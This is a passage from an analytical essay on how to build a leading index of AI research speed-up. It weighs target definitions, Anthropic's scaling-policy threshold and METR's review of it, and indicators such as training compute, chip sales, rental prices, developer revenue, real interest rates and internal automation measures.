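| Recession from March 2001 | Stock prices, interest rate spreads, unemployment claims | Studied afterwards | Some warning of weaker growth | No single figure |
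| Industrial production, 1989 to 2009 | Conference Board index | Real-time | Significant predictive power | One to six months |
| No recession, 2023 and 2024 | Conference Board rule | Real-time | False alarm | No recession by late 2026 |

Stock and Watson afterwards built an experimental index with the benefit of hindsight. Their list of 15 candidate indicators left out interest rates and exchange rates, which had failed in 1990, and included several that had done well, such as consumer expectations and stock prices. They then tried all 16,383 combinations of up to seven indicators and ranked them by how well they fitted the data up to September 1988. The best-fitting combination would have given a recession probability of between 84% and 92% from July to October 1990.

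The ranking used no data from 1990, but the test still wasn't fair because the list of indicators was chosen with hindsight. The same index did much worse than the original on earlier recessions, giving hardly any warning in 1969 and 1974 and ambiguous signals in 1979 and 1981. Stock and Watson concluded that choosing the right indicators in advance was still an unsolved problem.

Simple arithmetic shows how easily luck can look like skill. Suppose that each of 55 candidate series has an even chance of turning before any given recession, whether or not it has any real connection with the economy. If the series are independent, the number expected to lead all of *k* recessions by chance is

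55 × (1/2)^*k*

By chance alone, about 27 series would appear to lead a single recession, and three or four would appear to lead all four. An index made from those three or four would have a perfect record on past recessions but no ability to predict the next one. These estimates assume that the series are independent, which real series are not. Economists also require a plausible reason for each lead, which rules out some of the lucky series, though such a reason is easy to find once the outcome is known.

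A builder who picks the benchmarks or chip sales that happened to rise before the last acceleration will get an index that appears to have predicted it. This problem is worse for AI than for recessions because so few accelerations are on record. The best protection is to fix the components, publish the index every month, and keep each edition as it first appeared, as Stock and Watson did in 1989.

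## Choosing the event the index should predict

Fixing the components in advance helps only if the builder has also chosen the event to predict, because an indicator leads or lags only relative to a particular event. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that benchmark scores lag a speed-up in AI research, because the research behind a model is over by the time anyone tests it. The same scores may come years before any effect on economic growth, so they could belong in a leading index of growth but not in one of research speed.

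A vague target also lets a builder choose the event's date after seeing the data. With three possible events, three baseline periods and two thresholds, the builder has 18 dates to choose from, and almost any rising series will have moved before one of them.

### Jumps, changes of pace and steady curves

The closest thing to a turning point in AI progress is a lasting change in its pace, which is easy to confuse with two other patterns. The table shows three invented series of capability scores at six-month intervals.

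| Half-years since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Lasting change of pace | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| Steady curve | 100 | 110 | 122 | 136 | 152 | 170 | 190 |

In the top row the score gains an extra 10 points once and then goes back to its old pace. In the middle row the pace doubles and stays doubled. The two rows are identical up to the third half-year, so nobody could tell them apart until six months later, or longer if the scores were noisy.

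In the bottom row, each gain is 2 points larger than the one before, so the pace eventually doubles without a turning point. A rule that defines the event as a doubling of the earlier pace will still produce a date, but that date depends on the baseline. The pace is double the first gain of 10 points in the sixth half-year, but doesn't reach double the average of the first three gains, which is 12, until the eighth, a year later.

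Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale. If the length of task that AI can complete goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 at equal intervals, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings.

This confusion has already arisen with real data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at the Mythos model, and no other change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting change of pace much more plausible. Globaia reports that the same data fit both a pace that has settled at a new level and one that will keep rising. By its estimate, 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace has settled, and four to five if each gain speeds up the next.

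### Three possible targets

The target closest to the laboratories is a research speed-up, in which AI research advances some stated number of times faster than it did in an earlier period. Anthropic uses a version of this target with a factor of two. To find when the speed-up began, the index's builder would compare the slope of a capability score before and after each possible turning point. A comparison over a full year needs a year of data after the turning point, although a large change would show sooner.

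A more demanding target is expert parity, the point at which AI matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, uses a similar milestone, which Globaia describes as AI being at least as good as the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. To turn this into a date, someone has to list the tasks, recruit the experts and decide what "almost every" means. On a list of 200 tasks, a 90% rule requires success on 180 and a 95% rule on 190, and the extra ten could take much longer than the ten before them.

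The tests would also be slow. If a project takes an expert six months, collecting the human baseline takes six months too, unless someone has already done it. Outsiders may also have no access to the best model. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, that the company intended only for internal use.

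OpenAI has a narrower threshold of this kind, for AI that improves itself. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* objects that even the threshold's leading indicator would be triggered only once a model could already do AI research better than the best humans. It proposes instead halting development when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. That rule would be easier to state but hard to apply, because two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and in April 2026 METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

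The last target, a sustained rise in economic growth, comes closest to the usual meaning of transformative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses a twelve-series tracker to look for it as part of a broader transformation. A simpler rule would require GDP growth to average more than a stated rate for several years. The rate would have to be high. American growth exceeded 4% in every year from 1997 to 2000, so the dot-com boom would have counted as a transformation under a 4% rule.

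Suppose the rule requires growth to average 8% over three years, and growth jumps from 2% to 10% at the start of 2030. The average would not reach 8% until the spring of 2032, and statisticians would keep revising the figures after that.

The table compares the three targets. The delays are rough estimates.

| Target | Who uses it | How to fix the date | When the date would be known |
|---|---|---|---|
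| Research advances at a stated multiple of its earlier pace | Anthropic, as a safety threshold | Compare the slopes of a capability score | Several months to more than a year later |
| AI matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work | AI Futures Project, in its forecasts | Test AI against experts on a fixed list of tasks | Months later, or more if the model is unreleased |
| Economic growth rises and stays high | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, as part of a broader transformation | Average GDP growth over several years | Two years later or more |

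### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Zinner describes two ways to meet it. The first is for Anthropic to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, to two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. For the baseline, Anthropic considers both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

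The doubling refers to the capabilities of the models and not to the productivity of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how far apart these can be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. In her model, capability grows through increases in training compute and through better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Let *c* be the growth rate from compute and *a* the growth rate from algorithms. If compute keeps growing as before, overall progress doubles when algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor *k* such that

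*k* × *a* + *c* = 2 × (*a* + *c*), or *k* = 2 + *c*/*a*

*k* is 3 if algorithms used to contribute as much growth as compute, and 2.5 if they contributed twice as much. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experiments are equally important, labour has to speed up by a factor of *k*². Cotra allows for values of *k* between 2 and 3, which gives a factor of four to nine. She raises this to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

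The same assumptions imply that doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress only 20% to 30% faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even so, a target of "AI doubles the speed of research" would be reached at a very different date depending on whether it referred to researchers' productivity or to overall progress.

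Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the period up to July 15. In the public version, Anthropic said its leading indicators showed a less than twofold acceleration. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had read the private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. The private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible".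 Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The two organisations disagreed less than this suggests. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. A gap of 0.03 also means little given the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a factor of about two for October, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR's criticism is strongest on the wording, because a reader of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

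It is also unclear how much of the speed-up AI must cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up in October. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was then speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. October could count as a crossing if the rule requires the total pace to double with AI as a substantial cause, but not if it requires AI to double the pace by itself.

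Anthropic has since declared the threshold met in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a stock market flotation filing dated November 10. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on expectations is sensible for a safety rule, since waiting for proof could make the response too late. It is less suitable for an index, which would then be predicting a company's forecast. Outsiders also cannot check that forecast, because Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence behind it.

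A company can also change its definition. Anthropic reworded this threshold in 2026, and Mowshowitz expects developers to modify a threshold, or get around it, if a model crosses it without apparent harm. There can be good reasons to revise a safety policy, but an index needs its own fixed copy of the definition, or nobody can score its past predictions.

### Whether faster research would soon raise growth

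Some researchers expect expert parity and faster growth to follow soon after a research speed-up, because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cotra argues that this could compound very quickly, and the AI Futures Project gives its expert milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Expert-level AI could also help companies reorganise around it, which would shorten the wait for faster economic growth.

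Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) dispute the last part of this sequence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that advanced AI is a transformative technology, but they expect the pace of social transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. They reject the view that superintelligence would simply overcome such obstacles. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Electricity is a precedent for a long delay. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories saw their largest productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around electric motors.

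Current adoption is consistent with a delay. Globaia, using Stanford's figures, reports that the share of organisations deploying AI agents is still in the single digits in most business functions. But this shows only that adoption lags capability today, which both sides would expect. The two sides disagree about how much of the reorganisation AI could do itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory in 1900, but a company might use AI to rewrite its software and plan its operations. AI would be less able to shorten a construction project, a clinical trial or the passage of a law.

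The step from faster research to expert parity is uncertain too. METR's estimate of the speed-up applies to well-specified tasks, and Brinsa notes that it is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended work. An index could therefore predict research speed-ups correctly and still be of little use for predicting growth. The delay between faster research and growth might be two years or twenty, and there is no past case to estimate it from. Anyone mainly interested in the economy would need indicators of adoption and investment by ordinary businesses, even if these were useless for predicting progress inside a laboratory.

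### Writing the target down

The builder should write down the target and its dating rule before looking at candidate indicators. A research speed-up is probably the best main target for a first index, because it could be dated sooner than a lasting rise in growth and dating it doesn't require an agreed list of everything experts can do. The index should be called an index of research speed-up, so that readers do not take it for a forecast of GDP. Expert parity and economic growth can have separate dating rules, which would eventually show how long each takes to follow the research speed-up.

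A workable rule might date the event to the start of the first twelve-month period in which a named capability score rises at least four times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The factor is four because the pace may already have doubled, at least at Anthropic, so with a factor of two the event might have happened before the index launched. The rule also has to specify the version of the score, whether unreleased models count, and whether it covers one company or all frontier developers. If AI has to cause the acceleration, the rule should state how much of it AI must account for and what evidence would show that.

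Someone other than the index's builder should decide when the event has happened, because the builder has an interest in finding that it came just after the signal. For American recessions, the NBER's committee decides this.

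## Choosing compute and economic indicators

Because the target is a speed-up in AI research, a leading indicator has to change pace before the research does, and it has to be published before then. A series that turns six months ahead but takes eight months to publish arrives two months too late. Compute comes first in the causal order, so it is the natural place to look for leading indicators.

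### Training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Globaia gives a doubling time of nine months for training compute, but that matches Epoch AI's figure for chip sales.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute had kept growing five-fold a year, the record should have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025, yet Globaia still lists the first publicly announced run of that size as something to watch for. Either growth has slowed or developers have stopped publishing the figures, and the two would look the same in an index.

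Outsiders therefore have to estimate most of the recent values. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they can use a rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust it. If outsiders know the hardware instead, they can use

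*C* ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

For example, 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, supply about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

When a developer discloses neither, analysts look for indirect clues. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd inferred that Anthropic's Mythos was about five times larger from its price, which was about five times higher than before. Other analysts estimate compute from benchmark scores, assuming that equally capable models used similar compute. An index should exclude these benchmark-based estimates because they derive compute from the scores that it is supposed to predict.

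Errors in estimates of training compute can be as large as the lead time the index is meant to detect. Suppose the figures for chips, time and utilisation could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about two, which shifts a model five months along the trend. Growth rates are distorted only if the error changes over time, for instance when a developer stops publishing its figures.

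A monthly chart by Dror Poleg shows the highest compute estimate to date. This adds an upward bias, because a model whose compute analysts have overestimated is more likely to set the record. A builder can show how errors in the estimates affect the index by drawing each model's compute at random from its plausible range, recalculating the index, and repeating this a thousand times.

Even perfect estimates of training compute would arrive no earlier than benchmark scores, because outsiders learn about a training run when the model is released. Growth in training compute may also slow because runs stop getting longer, which has little to do with research. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then drop from 5 to about 3.6 times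 a year, although developers could respond by using more chips.

### Chips, data centres and capital spending

Chip sales come earlier in the process. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly six-fold in 2023. This computing power is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that credits Epoch AI, put the installed total above 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026.

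Sales are a better indicator than the installed total because they react faster. Suppose the total is 15 million and quarterly sales double from 3 million to 6 million. The sales series rises by 100%, but the total ends the quarter only 17% higher than it would have been. A weakness of both series is that most AI compute isn't at the frontier laboratories. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so total sales could slow while the laboratories' supply sped up.

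Data centres offer the longest potential lead, since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. But opening dates slip, and an owner may use a finished site to serve customers rather than to train models. National energy statistics are too broad to help much. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found only a slight uptick in the growth of electricity generation and nothing unusual in energy consumption.

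Capital spending measures the same construction in dollars. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasters expected them to spend roughly double that in 2026. The firms spent $155 billion in 2022, so their spending grew by about 35% a year from 2022 to 2025.

Wachter and Wachter argue that such investment reveals what the firms expect, because they risk bankruptcy if profits do not grow to match. This is better evidence than a press release, but the firms could all be wrong together, as railway investors were in the 1840s. The amount of compute a dollar buys also changes unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over that period, a measure of spending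 in dollars would have missed much of the growth in computing power.

### Chip rental prices

In spring 2026, renting an H100 cost around $2 an hour. Rental prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year as better chips came out, but Todd reports that they had just risen by 30% in four months. At that pace they would more than double in a year.

He watches them because the price of compute should approach the value of the work it can do. He estimates that one H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, at a hardware cost of about 20 cents an hour each. An American office worker costs about $50 an hour. If AI became a full substitute for such workers while chips stayed scarce, companies would bid chip rents up sharply.

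Rents are available daily and nobody revises them, so they could reveal a change in AI's usefulness months before official statistics do. But a shortage of memory chips or electricity would also raise rents, even without any progress in AI. Todd himself asks whether the rise was a temporary effect of the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools. A builder should compare rents with chip sales, because rising rents are stronger evidence of new demand when sales are also growing quickly.

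### Revenue of frontier developers

Todd's favourite indicator is revenue, which is hard to inflate because customers have to pay. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eight-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold.

The apparent acceleration in these figures could come from a shift in market share toward faster-growing companies. Suppose one company has revenue of $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has $1 billion and grows ten-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd describes a similar situation, with OpenAI growing three- to four-fold a year and Anthropic ten-fold.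 Averaging the companies' growth rates with fixed weights would remove the effect.

Revenue mostly lags capability, because customers pay for models that already exist. It also funds more compute, so it could still lead the next advance, but an index that includes both revenue and compute partly counts the same thing twice. Revenue data should improve as developers go public, because listed companies have to publish quarterly accounts.

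### Adoption, jobs and productivity

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. Surveys of individuals give different numbers depending on the question. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that usage reached 36% at the end of 2025, up from about 30% a year earlier. But about 13% of working-age adults used AI every day, and in mid-2025 AI was involved in 5.7% of working hours. The share of hours is the most informative of these measures, because a yes-or-no survey counts a firm that tries a chatbot once as an adopter.

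Job postings show what employers plan to do. Globaia, using the AI Index, counts roughly 48,000 American postings that mention AI-agent skills, a category that hardly existed before 2024. Some of that growth comes from a change in the terms employers use. Total employment is even harder to interpret. An economist at Capital Economics quoted in Fortune (2026) thought AI played a large part in the technology sector's rising output and falling employment, but attributed the earlier job cuts to overhiring during the pandemic.

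Productivity is the most direct measure of economic effect, but also one of the slowest. The statistics are published quarterly, more than a month late, and later revisions can be as large as the change we want to detect. New technology can even lower measured productivity at first, while staff spend time on reorganisation that produces nothing to sell.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that American productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025. Yet in July the tracker run by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which he directs, showed no break from recent levels. Both can be true because one strong year is well within the range of past variation. Establishing a change would take several such years, and the research speed-up would be long over by then.

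### Long-term interest rates

Financial markets could in principle give a much earlier signal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would drive up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Borrowers would have to offer savers more. In the simplest model,

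*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* is their willingness to move consumption between years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction raises the real rate just as extra impatience does. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them.

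In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly wrong.

However, bond yields are a weak indicator when the probability of transformative AI is small. Suppose that consumption will grow by 1% a year for 30 years, unless transformative AI raises growth to 30% for the last ten. With the values above, the 30-year real rate is 2.0% if investors rule AI out and 11.0% if they are certain of it. At a probability of 10% the rate is only 2.3%, and at 50% it is 4.1%. In August 2026, a 30-year inflation-linked bond sold at a real yield of 2.973%, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). In this example, that yield would imply a probability of about 27%, but if the rate without transformative AI were 3% instead of 2%, it would imply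 a probability of zero.

The statistical evidence for the theory is positive but weak. Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with forecasters' expectations of growth. For inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher, and this explained 21% to 27% of the variation in rates. In a larger sample that used ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, the corresponding increase was 0.19 points and explained 1% of the variation. An index depends on changes, and changes in expected growth from one survey to the next explained 1% to 6% of the variation in rate changes.

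The ten-year real yield at auction has since risen from 1.843% in November 2025 (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025) to 2.438% in July 2026, the highest since 2008 (Enna, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*, 2026). AI is probably not the main reason. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the US-Iran war. The Stanford tracker nevertheless moved real interest rates from neutral to mild evidence of a transformation.

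A more targeted test found the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the falls would mean investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) followed up an earlier version of the study. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones.

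Other explanations allow investors to be optimistic about AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. This may happen because AI enriches the owners of risky assets while everyone else has more reason to hold safe ones. Kung and Paron also dispute the pessimistic reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi cite their related work, in which good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

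Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede a related exception: if new goods kept extra consumption valuable no matter how rich people became, people would be as keen to save as before.

Before adding a series to an index, a builder has to know whether a rise or a fall in it signals progress. Economists disagree about this for interest rates, so the total should not include them.

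### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus took a different approach and asked what would change inside the economy before growth became explosive. In his model, output comes from labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Its growth rate is

*g*(output) = *α* × [*g*(technology) + *g*(capital)] + (1 − *α*) × *g*(labour)

The weight *α* is capital's share of income. If companies can easily replace labour with information capital, *α* rises towards one as computing gets cheaper. Output then depends almost entirely on capital, which the economy can produce in ever larger amounts, so growth keeps accelerating. If labour is hard to replace, its scarcity limits growth however cheap computing becomes. In one simulation, where technology improved by 10% a year and labour was fairly easy to replace, growth took about 70 years to become explosive.

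Nordhaus (2017) derived six tests from this model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and applied them to American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses three of them in its tracker.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
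| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about a century away | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, but over a century away | One strong series, two mild |
| Productivity gains are missing from official figures | Negative | Dropped until regular data exist |

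Nordhaus got his dates by extending trends. In his simulation, growth passed 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share reached 80%. That share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 80% in about 2100. Linear extrapolation is a poor guide to a process that is supposed to accelerate, so the dates are less useful than the pattern of results.

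That pattern has hardly changed in nine years. Capital's share and information capital still point towards a transformation, and productivity still does not. The tracker's thresholds are fairly easy to pass. A series counts as at least mild evidence if it is above 80% of simulated values. Six of the twelve series qualified, but two or three would be expected to do so by chance even if nothing had changed. These tests suit an index that targets economic growth better than one that targets research speed, because they can detect AI's effects only after it has spread through the economy.

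### Sorting the candidates

The table sorts the candidates by their likely timing relative to a research speed-up. The publication delays are approximate.

| Indicator | Latest value and growth | Frequency and delay | Revisions | Likely timing | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity | Largest site 1.5 million H100-equivalents; no comparable growth rate | Irregular | Opening dates slip | Leading | Sites may not be for training |
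| Capital spending | $380 billion in 2025; about double expected in 2026 | Quarterly, one month | Small | Leading | Firms can all be wrong together |
| Chip sales | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Quarterly, one to three months | Moderate | Leading | Most chips go elsewhere than frontier laboratories |
| Chip rental prices | About $2 an hour in spring 2026; up 30% in four months | Daily, no delay | None | Coincident | Supply shortages |
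| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest known run; trend of five-fold a year | With each release, weeks to months | Large | Coincident | Developers don't disclose it |
| Developers' revenue | Growing eight-fold a year in early 2026 | Irregular, weeks | Moderate | Coincident or lagging | Shifts in market share |
| Job postings for AI-agent skills | About 48,000, from almost none before 2024 | Yearly in the AI Index, months | Small | Lagging | Changes in vocabulary |
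| Firms' adoption | Nearly 10% in August 2025, from under 4% two years earlier | Every two weeks, weeks | Small | Lagging | Counts trivial use |
| Productivity growth | Roughly doubled in 2025, by Brynjolfsson's account | Quarterly, over a month | Large | Lagging | One good year proves little |
| Capital's share of income | Rising by about 0.5 points a year in Nordhaus's data | Quarterly, two to three months | Large | Lagging | Continues an old trend |
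| Ten-year real interest rate | 2.438% in July 2026, up 0.6 points in eight months | Daily, no delay | None | Leading in theory | Disputed direction |

The three leading series all measure the supply of compute, so they would miss a speed-up that came from better methods. Globaia reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up. An index for this target therefore needs to measure research itself and use chip sales and capital spending as its main compute components. Data-centre capacity could be added once someone publishes it as a regular series. Adoption and productivity belong in a separate index of economic growth.

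## Choosing indicators of research output

Papers and patents are the easiest measures of research to obtain, but they largely miss the work inside leading companies. Measures of how much AI contributes to that work are closer to what the index is meant to measure, but the companies control most of the data.

### Papers and patents

Counts of papers and patents show how large a field is, which topics attract people and where those people work. The AI Index reports both every year. Paper counts are fairly current, because AI researchers usually post papers online before peer review. Patent counts lag much more, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it.

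Neither count tracks frontier research well. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that the most consequential AI research happens inside frontier companies, which outsiders can only partly observe. These companies choose what to publish. Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, and its competitors built on it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training method and training compute. A company has most reason to keep a method secret when it works well, so publications could fall while research speeds up.

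AI-written text makes paper counts overstate research progress. If AI halves the time it takes to write a paper, the same researchers can publish twice as many without making any more discoveries. Weighting papers by citations would filter out some weak ones, but citations take years to accumulate. A rise in either the raw or the citation-weighted count could accompany faster or slower research, so the index should leave both out.

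### How much of the research AI performs

A more direct approach is to list the tasks that make up AI research and record how much of each one AI does. Economists who study automation usually take their tasks from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a narrower list of over sixty tasks in six categories. One category covers running experiments and systems, for instance, and part of it is watching training runs, catching problems and restoring the run to a healthy state. Epoch AI rates each task on this scale:

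| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal, such as occasional lookups or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task, while a human does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a general request while a human supervises |
| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

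Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. The list may also go out of date. Human researchers write memos to share their findings, but AI agents may not need to, and future systems may do research in ways that look nothing like human work.

Anthropic applied the scale to its own staff's work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The report covers how much AI research AI performs (the automation index), how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method behind the index in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy ending in 378 specific kinds of task. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind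 and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. In August 2026 AI led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. AI had at least a collaborative role in over 90% of the work, but did none of it autonomously.

The jump from 1% to 26% may overstate the underlying change, because it counts only work that has reached level 4. Suppose that in both months 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and the rest was at level 2. The average rating would have risen only from 2.91 to 3.16. If AI improves steadily, the share of work at or above any one level will tend to rise slowly, then quickly as most tasks reach that level, then slowly again. A builder could mistake the quick rise for an acceleration in research. The average rating is less prone to this error, although it gives the step from level 2 to 3 the same weight as the step from 3 to 4.

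The share also depends on how finely someone divides the work. If AI leads two tasks out of ten, the share is 20%. Splitting one of those two into four smaller tasks raises the share to five out of thirteen, or 38%. Weighting tasks by the hours people used to spend on them would remove this effect.

Using Claude as the rater could also disrupt a monthly series, because the ratings could change when Anthropic replaces the rating model, even if the work hasn't changed. Rating the same tasks with both models would show the size of the break, and regularly comparing their ratings with those of the staff who do the work would show which model's ratings to trust.

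Even a perfect measure of automation would not be a measure of speed. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

With *p* at 26%, the result cannot exceed 1.35, even if AI does its part instantly. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up the tasks on which it only collaborates. This formula is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic already faces the kind of bottleneck it describes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's staff cannot review code as fast as Claude now produces it.

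### Code output

Another approach is to measure what researchers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring AI's effect on AI development requires evidence from inside the companies, because public benchmarks cannot reveal it. Its best-known figure is that the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day into Anthropic's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* gives the baseline as 2024 alone, and adds that Anthropic thinks lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

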